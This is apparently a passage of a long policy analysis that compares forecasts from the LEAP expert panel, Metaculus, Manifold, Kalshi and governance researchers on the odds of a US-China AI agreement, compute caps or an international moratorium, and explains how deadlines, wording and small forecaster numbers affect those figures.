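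The 50% isn't a ceiling on the chance of a treaty either. A compute cap could stop developers from training the largest models, and then no government would need to restrict their release. In principle, someone could expect a treaty and no release restriction, although few people probably do.

National action can still affect the odds of an international limit. A government that has restricted its own companies has a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, and nine years later it signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited those chemicals internationally. But governments also act alone to keep a technology away from rivals. The June directive cut off access for foreigners but not for Americans, which gives other governments little encouragement to negotiate.

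### The wave on security and geopolitics

A question about treaties would fit best in the panel's wave on security and geopolitics, which the institute ran between the end of Wave 4 in December 2025 and the start of Wave 8 in April 2026. The institute's posts on Waves 8 and 9 mention that wave by theme but do not repeat its forecasts.

The institute's published highlights from the first four waves and Wave 9 include no probability for an AI treaty, a US-China agreement or a limit on computing power. After Wave 9, the institute planned a wave on the benefits of AI, which is less likely to include such a question. The release-restriction forecast is not a substitute for a treaty forecast. The institute keeps the full list of questions and forecasts on the panel's website, where any treaty forecast would appear.

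Any forecast from the geopolitics wave would also predate the September summit and the diplomacy that followed it.

One reader of *Introducing LEAP* suggested asking for conditional forecasts about specific measures to reduce risk. Such forecasts would be a natural way to study treaties, since panelists could, for example, estimate the chance of a disaster with and without a compute cap. The institute replied that it tends to study risk in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know a particular risk well, but that later waves would include some risk questions.

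### Professions, experts and superforecasters compared

In the first three waves, the institute found little sign that economists were more doubtful of rapid AI progress than people in the industry. It compared each pair of the four professions on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. This made 408 comparisons, six for each of 68 forecasts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 32 of the comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

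At the institute's 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20 such results if the professions did not differ. The institute considers 32 similar to chance. It is somewhat more than 20, but the comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered many questions and an unusual answer from one profession affects three of the six pairs.

The tests could still have missed real differences. With 60 to 100 people in each profession, a standard test will often fail to detect a gap smaller than about half the typical spread of individual answers. The finding is good evidence against a large divide between economists and AI engineers, but weaker evidence that they think alike.

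Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers, which were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. One of the larger gaps was over self-driving cars, which the median expert thought would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and the median superforecaster thought would provide 8%. Drug discovery was the exception, with superforecasters expecting AI to contribute more to it than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same pattern in Wave 4, on subjects such as data centres and hiring.

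Experts and superforecasters can agree and still be wrong. In Wave 4, the institute asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast four to five years early. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. But the institute's earlier research had found that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on other tests too.

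These comparisons were about technology and its effects, so they don't show that the professions would agree about diplomacy. A RAND analyst may be no better than an economist at predicting how many work hours AI will assist, but could know far more about how arms-control talks fail. On the release restriction, the institute's post gives matching 2030 medians for experts and superforecasters but doesn't separate the policy group from the other experts. The match is still informative because superforecasters often start from base rates, and the few precedents for a government restricting the release of an AI system on safety grounds might have led them to give lower odds than the experts.

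### The dispute over the 23% figure

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely resemble the slow one.

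A reader objected to this in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, complaining in part that the launch post called the 23% the chance of the rapid scenario and left out the words "most closely". Those words change the meaning considerably. If AI in 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid descriptions but slightly nearer to the rapid one, the rapid scenario is the best match, even if AI has not cured any cancers.

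The more serious objection was that the 23% might not be a probability. No official statistic will show which of three scenarios the world resembles, so the institute planned to settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030. It had asked respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, so they were forecasting shares of a vote. The reader compared this with a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, when his chance of winning the election could be 70% or 90%.

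Experts can give the same 23% answer while disagreeing about how likely a majority is to choose "rapid". Suppose one expert is sure that the panel will be as divided in 2030 as it is now and that 23% of its members will choose "rapid", whatever happens. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority choosing "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

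The original reading has some basis. If an expert gives the average share she expects, her answer equals the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". If nearly all panelists are likely to agree by then, this is close to the chance that the rapid scenario is the best match. But panelists disagree a great deal today, and nobody knows whether they will agree after five more years of evidence.

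The institute accepted the criticism and changed both the white paper and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal had also raised the problem with the institute and later published a longer explanation.

The correction means that the 23% and 28% from the first wave cannot be used as scenario probabilities when combining the panel's later forecasts. In Wave 9, the institute asked for several forecasts twice, once assuming rapid progress by 2030 and once assuming slow progress. A reader needs the probability of each scenario to combine these into an overall forecast. In Wave 8, the institute again relied on a future vote, this time on whether artificial general intelligence exists, but it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that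 it does. Panelists can answer that with a true probability, and the vote will show whether a majority agreed.

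## Metaculus and prediction markets on a US-China agreement

Metaculus asks its users directly for the probability of a US-China limit by a set date, a forecast that neither CFR's results nor LEAP's published highlights include. In June 2026, the combined forecast of 144 users was a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Older Metaculus questions and prediction markets on similar events have produced figures from 1% to 71%, but their wording and deadlines differ, and most drew fewer than thirty people.

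### Nine percent before 2029

The 9% appears among the related questions in Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*. It is the probability that the US and China reach "an agreement to limit frontier AI development", which can be looser than a treaty. If Trump and Xi jointly promised that no company in either country would train a model above a certain size, that would count even if the promise were not legally binding. The incident channel from the September summit and the understanding on military operations would not count, because neither limits development.

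The June forecast predates that summit and Trump's later remarks against global regulation. It should also have fallen since then because less time remains for an agreement. If forecasters thought one equally likely in each of the 31 months remaining in early June and didn't change their minds, their forecast would have fallen from 9% to about 7% by early December, after six months without an agreement. A forecast still at 9% in December would mean that they had come to think an agreement more likely in any given month.

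Metaculus users think a weaker form of cooperation is much more likely. In July 2026, 86 forecasters gave a 35% chance of a new international AI safety organisation in which at least three G7 countries take part (*Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*). This could happen without the United States or China, which is not in the G7, and the organisation would not need the power to restrict anything. Metaculus lists AI-related disasters among the factors that raise the odds, and American opposition to AI safety agreements among those that lower them. But it also lists "US opposes international AI oversight" as a factor that raises them. That may be a mistake, or it may reflect the reasoning that other countries would respond by building their own organisation.

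Forecasters give a ban on one military use of AI lower odds than a limit on frontier development. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the US would sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons by the start of 2031. The odds are this low even though governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

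### The 40% for American compute restrictions

In the same June list, Metaculus gives a 39.9% probability for "US Compute Capacity Restrictions before 2050", based on 106 forecasters. The question covers a national measure, which Congress could pass without consulting China, so the figure doesn't measure the odds of an international compute cap.

The restriction may also differ from the caps that treaty proposals describe. The Metaculus question *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050*, by the user haukurth, refers to capacity, which suggests a limit on how much hardware someone may own. A similar Manifold question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, explicitly refers to the amount that individuals or companies may have. A company could stay within an ownership limit and still train a very large model by running its chips for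 longer.

A dozen Metaculus users expected AI systems capable of developing AI software to arrive in July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. The United States imposed no restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast, and the predicted delay of 15 months cannot be tested.

### "Signed by" and "party to"

Two older Metaculus questions show how much a few words can matter. Both concern "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development", and both ask about 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. In Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, the United States and China have to sign the treaty. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on 12 March 2024, they have to be party to it. Metaculus showed these forecasts in December 2024:

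| Year | US and China sign a treaty | US and China are party to a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% |

Signing a treaty is legally different from becoming a party to it. A country signs to show that it approves the text and intends to join. It becomes a party once it has formally agreed to be bound, usually by ratifying, and the treaty is in force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, and neither has ratified it. A forecasting question on whether they would sign that treaty would have resolved as yes that day, but a question on whether they would become parties to it would still be open thirty years later.

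A US president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty in the constitutional sense, which is a good reason to give the second question lower odds. Presidents can also make executive agreements, which may bind the country as soon as the president signs. If forecasters expected an AI deal to take that form, they should have given nearly the same answer to both questions.

The two questions also word their deadlines differently, but both cover the period up to the start of the named year. One asks whether the treaty will be signed "before the following years". The other asks whether the two countries will be party to it "in the following years", which could be read as allowing up to twelve more months. But Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of that question as no on 1 January 2025, which would have been far too early if "in 2025" meant any time that year.

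The percentages are community predictions, which combine many users' forecasts. For the 2025 part, Metaculus published a Community Baseline Score of 98.2, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty earns 100. A steady forecast of just over 1% for a treaty would have earned about 98.2, which is consistent with the 1% shown in December 2024.

Both questions define a treaty broadly. It could include many other countries, and it could merely monitor AI development, for example by having inspectors count chips, without limiting it. So even the "party to" figures are not the odds of a cap or a pause. The 9% question does require the agreement to limit development, but the agreement doesn't have to be a treaty.

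Dividing the 2035 figures, 30% by 58%, implies about a 52% chance that a treaty signed by both countries by then would be ratified and bind both. This assumes that the same people answered both questions carefully. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so different people may have answered each one, and part of the gap between the figures could arise because one group was more optimistic.

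By 2025, the gap between "signed" and "party to" for 2035 had narrowed from 28 points to 15. That year, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put "signed" at 26%, 40% and 50% for the three dates, and "party to" at 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035.

### Converting a deadline into an annual rate

The annual rate in each interval shows whether forecasters expect a treaty to become more or less likely as time passes. The calculation is the one behind the rates for LEAP's release restriction, written out for any interval:

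r = 1 − ((1 − P2) / (1 − P1))^(1/years)

P1 and P2 are the cumulative probabilities at the start and end of the interval. The division gives the chance that the event does not happen during the interval, and the root converts this to the chance that it does not happen in a single year.

Take "signed" between 2030 and 2035. P1 is 0.35 and P2 is 0.58, so the division is 0.42 / 0.65, or 0.646. The fifth root of 0.646 is about 0.916, and the annual rate is 8.4%. In the first interval, P1 is zero because no treaty existed at the start of 2025. The December 2024 forecasts imply these rates:

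| Interval | "Signed" | "Party to" |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 6.5% | 2.1% |

The forecasts imply about a one-in-twelve chance each year that an agreement will be signed, almost constant for ten years and then slightly lower. The probability rises from 35% to 58% because the later forecast covers more years, not because forecasters expected conditions to improve. The forecasts show no sign that they expected a particular summit, election or technical breakthrough to make an agreement more likely.

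The "party to" rate halves. Forecasters may have thought the late 2020s offered the best opportunity, perhaps because governments would find AI easier to restrict before their economies and armed forces depended on it. The rate could also fall because forecasters were unsure whether a treaty was possible at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a treaty is politically impossible and that it has a 10% chance of happening each year. Her rate for the first year is 5%. If ten years pass without a treaty, she will have good reason to suspect that it was impossible all along, and her rate will fall to about 2.6%, even though she never expected politics to get worse.

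The timing of the "party to" forecasts is harder to explain. Ratification comes after signing, so it should lower the odds most for the earliest date. If the two countries had an 8% chance each year of signing a treaty, and half of the treaties they signed came into force two years later, the chance of being party to one would be about 11% by 2030, 24% by 2035 and 33% by 2040. The crowd forecast 20%, 30% and 37%, which is close to the calculated figure for 2040 but nearly double it for 2030. The "party to" forecasters either expected a quick deal that took effect on signature or did not think much about ratification.

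The current question's forecast of 9% before 2029 implies an annual rate of about 3.6% over the 31 months from June 2026. That is less than half the "signed" rate of December 2024 and slightly below the first "party to" rate. If the rate held, the probability of an agreement would reach about 27% by 2035 and 39% by 2040. But forecasters may not expect it to hold, and we can't infer their views on the 2030s from a question that only covers the years before 2029.

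American compute restrictions have a lower annual probability than a US-China agreement, even though their overall probability is higher, at 40% against 9%. The 40% covers 23 and a half years, which works out to about 2.1% a year. One government's decision would normally be easier to get than an agreement between two. The forecasters may have pictured a modest agreement and a severe domestic law, or the two groups of forecasters may just disagree.

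The conversion also helps to separate changes in forecasters' views from the effect of passing time. In October 2024, haukurth's question stood at 42%, with 100 forecasters. By June 2026, it was at 39.9%. A constant annual rate would have brought it to 39.8%, so their view of American restrictions had barely changed. The "signed" forecasts fell by more than passing time would explain. In January 2025, they stood at 35%, 59% and 71% on Metaculus. A year without a treaty would have lowered the 2040 figure by about three points, but it fell by 21.

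### Markets on a moratorium or a treaty

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. According to Manifold, every user starts with 1,000 units of its currency, mana, which cannot be converted to cash. Anyone can create a question, and several are about limits on AI.

The market closest to the question of an international pause is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In March 2026, its price implied a 23% chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033, though only nine people had traded.

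Its resolution criteria are unusually thorough. Governments would have to halt the training or deployment of frontier systems beyond some threshold, or set strict compute or capability limits clearly intended to prevent AGI, and they would have to enforce the halt with something like inspections, chip controls or penalties. A ban on autonomous weapons alone does not count, and if the intention to enforce is unclear, the market should resolve no.

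However, China does not have to agree. The moratorium qualifies if the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt it, or if some of the major powers adopt it and commit to enforcing it against the rest through pressure such as sanctions and credible threats of further escalation, which could include cyber or military measures. The 23% therefore covers both a deal between the United States and China and a US threat against China for refusing one. The price does not show how the nine traders divided it between the two. Coordinated national policies would be enough in either case, without a treaty.

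In another market from March 2026, about signs of an approaching AI "singularity", Manifold gave a 9% chance that at least the United States and China would agree by the start of 2027 to restrict frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. Three months later, Metaculus also gave 9%, but for a deadline two years further off. The Manifold figure implied an annual rate of about 11%, three times the Metaculus rate, even though Manifold also required that the agreement be intended to reduce extinction risks. The two governments signed no such agreement in September or November, so this option will very probably resolve as no. An AI system manages the market and searches the web and the social network X before deciding how to resolve an option.

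The market closest to the actual agenda of US-China talks had no traders. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* resolves yes only if the two governments jointly commit, by the end of 2027, to a specific set of tests for AI systems. Recognising each other's separate standards would not count. Agreeing on tests would not restrict anyone, but a treaty that did would probably need them. An automated system wrote the question in April 2026 and estimated the chance at 7%. The market displayed 25%, which can only have been the opening price because nobody had traded.

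Some markets that mention a "pause" or "slowdown" can resolve yes without any agreement between states. A "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 on Manifold requires two of three developments: an agreement among at least three of the top five AI-producing countries, voluntary slowdowns by three of the top five labs, or substantial regulatory barriers in three of those countries. The second and third would be enough without an agreement. Another Manifold option covers a pause of at least a month in 2026 that frontier companies agree on among themselves.

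The real-money prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on related subjects. *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, showed a Kalshi contract priced at 13%. The contract pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. One lab could trigger a payout by suspending one project. The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September may have been enough, depending on whether slowing down counts as pausing.

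In April 2026, Polymarket had a contract on whether an "AI data center moratorium" would pass before 2027, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, which tracks trading there. A law against building data centres might slow AI development, but local or national legislatures would normally pass it. Someone searching these sites for an AI moratorium could therefore mistake the contract's odds for a forecast of an international agreement.

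This table converts the main forecasts to annual rates. The last column assumes a constant rate from the month of the forecast to the deadline.

| Event | Platform and month | Forecast | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 9% | 3.6% |
| US-China agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | Manifold, March 2026 | 9% | 11% |
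| Moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026 | 23% | 3.3% |
| US compute restrictions before 2050 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 39.9% | 2.1% |
| US signs a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 5% | 1.0% |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 35% | 16% |

An enforced moratorium should be much less likely than an agreement to limit development, but its annual rate is almost the same. This could be partly because a moratorium could happen without China, and partly because only nine people traded.

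### Few forecasters, distant payoffs

Metaculus calculates its community prediction as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. When few people take part, newcomers can move it substantially even if no one else changes their forecast. The "signed" question had 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 later that year. With equal weights, the median of 19 forecasts is the tenth from the bottom. If seven people then join with forecasts lower than all of these, the median drops to between the sixth and seventh of the original forecasts. The fall from 71% to 50% for 2040 may therefore be due more to a change in who was forecasting than to developments in diplomacy.

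Even fewer people, eleven, answered a conditional question in Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale*. They gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition came true, but there was no treaty. A fight over a Chinese app could plausibly worsen relations, but with so few forecasters, one or two careless answers could produce the four-point gap.

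Long deadlines discourage people from correcting a wrong price. Suppose the moratorium market used dollars, and a trader was sure that the true chance was 10%, not the market's 23%. She could pay 77 cents for a "no" share worth 90 cents on average. Her expected profit would be 17%, but over almost eight years that is only about 2% a year. She could earn more from a government bond, so she would not make the trade. Play money creates a milder version of the same problem, because mana locked up until 2034 cannot earn anything in next month's markets.

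Metaculus users don't have to lock up money, but those who answer for 2040 will wait more than a decade for their score, and many will have lost interest by then. If they never return, their forecasts go out of date, and giving recent forecasts extra weight helps only if other people keep answering. The exact match between the 2024 and 2026 figures for American compute restrictions could mean that a hundred people carefully adjusted for the passing months, or that most of them never looked at the question again and a few newcomers happened to pull the median down by two points.

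A more unusual distortion arises in bets on an AI moratorium, because a trader can't collect on a "no" share if unrestricted AI kills everyone. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of a moratorium, and a 20% chance of extinction if there is none. She then has an 82% chance of being alive to be paid, including the 10% chance of a moratorium, so she should pay about 12 cents for "yes", not 10. The effect is probably small in practice. In Metaculus's collection of AI questions, 140 forecasters put the chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI at 2%.

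Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. That collection, which a user moderates, had 11 questions and two followers in 2025. Its most popular question, about when AI systems would be able to program other AI systems, had 627 forecasters, while the treaty questions had 22 and 26. People who seek out a treaty question may know more about the subject than other forecasters. They may also care more about the result; one user commented "I hope so..." under Manifold's moratorium market.

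Real-money exchanges also have rules that exclude some well-informed people. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading on the pause contract. The rule protects other traders from insiders, but it also keeps out the lab employees who would be the first to know of a pause. The same rule on a treaty contract would exclude the negotiators.

Prices on these exchanges can also move for no apparent reason. Octagon AI tracked a Kalshi contract on whether the US government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. If forecasts of a US-China agreement had moved by a few points in the week of the September summit, that would have been weak evidence that the summit had changed anyone's mind.

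### What can be said for the figures

Forecasts from different platforms are sometimes closer than they look once their deadlines are taken into account. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is similar to the Kalshi contract that Octagon AI tracked. Its forecast was 20% with 82 forecasters, and 23% with 111 by June 2026. Kalshi's 34% to 43% looks much higher, but its deadline is a year later. Metaculus's forecast implies an annual rate of just under 10%, and Kalshi's prices imply between 11% and 14%. These rates are fairly close for two crowds with different incentives, which gives some reason to trust the 9% forecast for a US-China agreement too, although there is no busy real-money market on such an agreement to check it against.

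Metaculus also ranks its users by their scores on past questions and hires some of the best as Pro Forecasters for commissioned work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) relied on these Pro Forecasters, who come from the top 2% of thousands of competitors. Pro Forecasters and LEAP's superforecasters are selected for their records, whereas anyone can contribute to the community predictions on the treaty questions. Still, users with a good record have a reason to protect it, unlike respondents to an anonymous opinion survey.

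Manifold, which uses play money, reports that it beat every other prediction market platform on the 2022 US midterm elections and roughly matched the election forecaster FiveThirtyEight. Those elections had polls, a fixed date and many interested traders, but the question of a moratorium by 2034 has none of these. The result is evidence that people will forecast carefully without cash at stake, but it does little to support a price that nine traders set.

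The treaty forecasts have hardly been tested. The parts of the questions that have resolved, such as whether there would be a treaty before 2025, all resolved as no after forecasts of about 1%. Those forecasts are weak evidence of skill, because anyone who could see that no negotiations were under way could have made them. Judging the forecasters' accuracy requires checking whether events they put at 9% happen about 9% of the time, which takes many questions on many subjects.

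For now, the 9% deserves more weight than any other forecast on these platforms about a US-China limit. Several times as many people forecast on that question as on the older treaty questions, and its deadline is near enough that they can expect to be scored while they still care about the result. The forecasts for 2035 and 2040 are better evidence of how a few interested people imagined the future in 2024 and 2025 than of how likely a limit is. Those people weren't necessarily hopeful about what governments would do, even after a catastrophe. In the same small collection, 34 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 78% if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

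## What AI governance researchers have said about the odds

Governance researchers write most of the proposals for international limits on AI, but surveys have mainly asked them what they want and seldom what they expect. No large survey of the group seems to have asked for the probability or date of a treaty, a compute cap or a pause. The nearest equivalent is a European panel whose members rated the likelihood of strong global rules on a five-point scale in 2024. One researcher published detailed probabilities in 2023, but the main ones assume that leaders and the public have already become alarmed about AI.

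### Surveys about what should happen

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in October and November 2022. It invited 229 people who it believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist angle, meaning a concern with the very long-run future, and 107 responded. They said when they expected transformative AI and how high they thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was. On policy, they said how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals. Support for funding a goal is weak evidence of its odds, because someone could back work on a treaty with a 2% chance of success if the benefit would be enormous. The survey closed in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, before almost all the diplomacy on frontier AI.

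The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 51 of the 92 experts it approached from AI companies, universities and civil society replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Even "avoid capabilities jumps", which drew the most disagreement (16.2%), had a positive average score.

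Those statements were about companies, so the answers don't even measure support for a treaty. They show how easily experts agree that something should happen. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* attributes the consensus partly to abstract wording that didn't specify how a company would carry out each practice. Company employees agreed more strongly than academics did, but an employee who endorses a practice usually can't make the employer adopt it. A survey that asked whether states should agree on limits would have the same problem, because respondents who support limits usually can't make states adopt them.

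More recent surveys also leave out the odds of international limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, 155 of them with expertise in governance failure, about which risks deserve priority. In October 2025, Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, surveyed participants in a conference on AI and international politics. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants split evenly on whether to combine military and civilian AI dialogues. Perry World House also asked them when artificial general intelligence would arrive, but not whether countries would agree on a treaty.

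### Twenty-two Europeans on global rules

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked a panel of experts both what they wanted to happen and what they expected to happen. They ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements among experts. In April 2024, they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. The 22 who answered the first round were eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

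Two of the statements they rated bear on international limits. One was that by the end of the decade, "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist through multilateral treaties or governance bodies. The other was that in the next few years, safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models. The percentages that Ojanen and colleagues published correspond to these numbers of people:

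| Statement | Unlikely or very unlikely | Neutral | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance by the end of the decade | 8 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 6 of 22 | 18 of 21 |
| Severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 10 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 10 of 21 |

Neither row gives the odds of an international limit. A new United Nations body could count as a robust instrument even if it had no binding powers, and a single government could severely restrict large models on its own.

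Ojanen and colleagues describe a "desirability-probability gap". On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave global governance an average of 4.38 for desirability and 2.91 for probability. The researchers suggest that the idea of an AI race contributes to the gap, because governments fear that the rules experts prefer would make them lose. One respondent doubted that anyone would restrict large models, since even the EU, which the respondent considered one of the regions most open to regulation, had settled for very basic safeguards on the largest open-source ones.

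The gap is real, but the panel was less pessimistic than the article's conclusion implies. Ojanen and colleagues write there that experts saw international governance and citizen participation as "most improbable". Respondents rated the probability of eight statements, and global governance ranked fifth. Restrictions on large models ranked lower, as did the claim that EU regulation would drive innovators away. More than a quarter of the panel thought robust global governance was likely within about six years.

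This panel is too small to support strong conclusions, since each person accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Nearly nine in ten of those invited did not take part in the first round. All the respondents were European AI experts, and they answered more than two years before the Trump-Xi summit. Ojanen and colleagues also acknowledge that the panel may have had more faith in formal regulation because it included so few people from industry.

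### A conditional forecast from 2023

In spring 2023, a governance researcher at Rethink Priorities published a forecast for one kind of US-China agreement. The forecast is one person's view, and the researcher described several of the estimates as guesses, but it is the most detailed attempt by someone in the field to work out how likely a limit is and how long it would take.

The agreement would ban governments and companies from carrying out training runs that are highly likely to produce powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with human intentions. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so the rules would use proxies such as the size of the run. In practice, this comes close to a compute cap. Inspectors and mechanisms built into chips would check compliance, and members would stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The agreement would not have to be a treaty,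 and the researcher gave at least a 40% chance that any such agreement would start out as something less formal.

The researcher was about 90% confident that the agreement would require a "risk awareness moment" among policy elites in the United States or China, after which they would be so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures would become possible, though not inevitable. The researcher was 60% confident that the general public in at least one of the two countries would have to be alarmed too. One alarmed country might be enough, because it could offer the other concessions in return for joining.

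The main forecast assumes that elites and the public in both the United States and China have become alarmed, and that the equivalent of at least ten full-time governance researchers are pushing for the agreement. Under those assumptions, the researcher gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally settle on what they wanted from China. If they did, the researcher gave a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow, meaning talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. The combined chance is 42%, which the researcher rounded to 40%.

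The main reason for optimism was that alarmed governments would see the agreement as a good way to reduce the danger. The reasons for doubt were that the United States might not trust China to comply, both countries would lose the benefits of the forbidden training runs, and either might refuse inspections strict enough to satisfy the other.

To estimate how long an agreement would take, the researcher looked at how long past ones had taken:

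| Past agreements | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the safeguards agreements. The researcher estimated four years from the moment of alarm to signature, with a 90% chance that the true figure would lie between two and eight. Frightened leaders would hurry, but AI is harder to verify than missiles, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

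The timing estimate has firmer support than the 40%, because the table includes only agreements that succeeded. It shows how long success takes but not how often proposals fail. The researcher looked for data on the share of proposed agreements that states conclude, found none, and based the 60% and 70% on weighing the arguments. The researcher also did not estimate how likely the moments of alarm were to come in time, so the forecast gives no overall probability of an agreement.

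Someone who accepts these numbers can still calculate the odds of an agreement by a given date. The researcher pictured a roughly lognormal distribution for the delay, so a delay half as long as the middle estimate is about as likely as one twice as long. If both countries reached the point of alarm at the start of 2027 and researchers pushed hard, serious talks would have about a 25% chance of producing a signature within three years and about an 83% chance within six. Multiplying by 40% gives a 2% chance of a signed agreement by the end of 2028, 10% by the end of 2029 and 33% by the end of 2032.

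Those figures are conditional on the alarm occurring. If it has a one-in-four chance of coming at the start of 2027, the 10% falls to 2.5%, plus a little for alarms that come slightly later. Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November suggests that the alarm has not come yet, at least at the top of the American government.

### What treaty drafters say about feasibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has published one of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models had already exceeded, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for this does not exist, and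 that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about what would happen if leaders understood the risk. They believe those leaders would find the will to act, and that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. Their view, like the 2023 forecast, places most of the difficulty in the first step. They propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now.

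To argue for urgency, they cite a roughly 10% chance of human extinction as a common view among experts, and a 2023 estimate by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of a 20% chance of catastrophe. They describe the agreement's political prospects in words rather than numbers, and the estimates of danger don't indicate whether governments will sign a treaty.

Delay would also make the agreement harder to design. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 81 over the four years of negotiation in the 2023 forecast. A developer could then use about 1.2 × 10²² operations to reach an ability that had taken 10²⁴ when talks began, so the ceiling would have to fall almost to the level at which monitoring starts. This is why the draft also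 restricts research on algorithms, which governments may well be less willing to accept than a cap on chips.

Verification is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. These proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. If that works, a treaty could start before the tools are ready, but verification would be more intrusive in the early years, and governments may be unwilling to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres.

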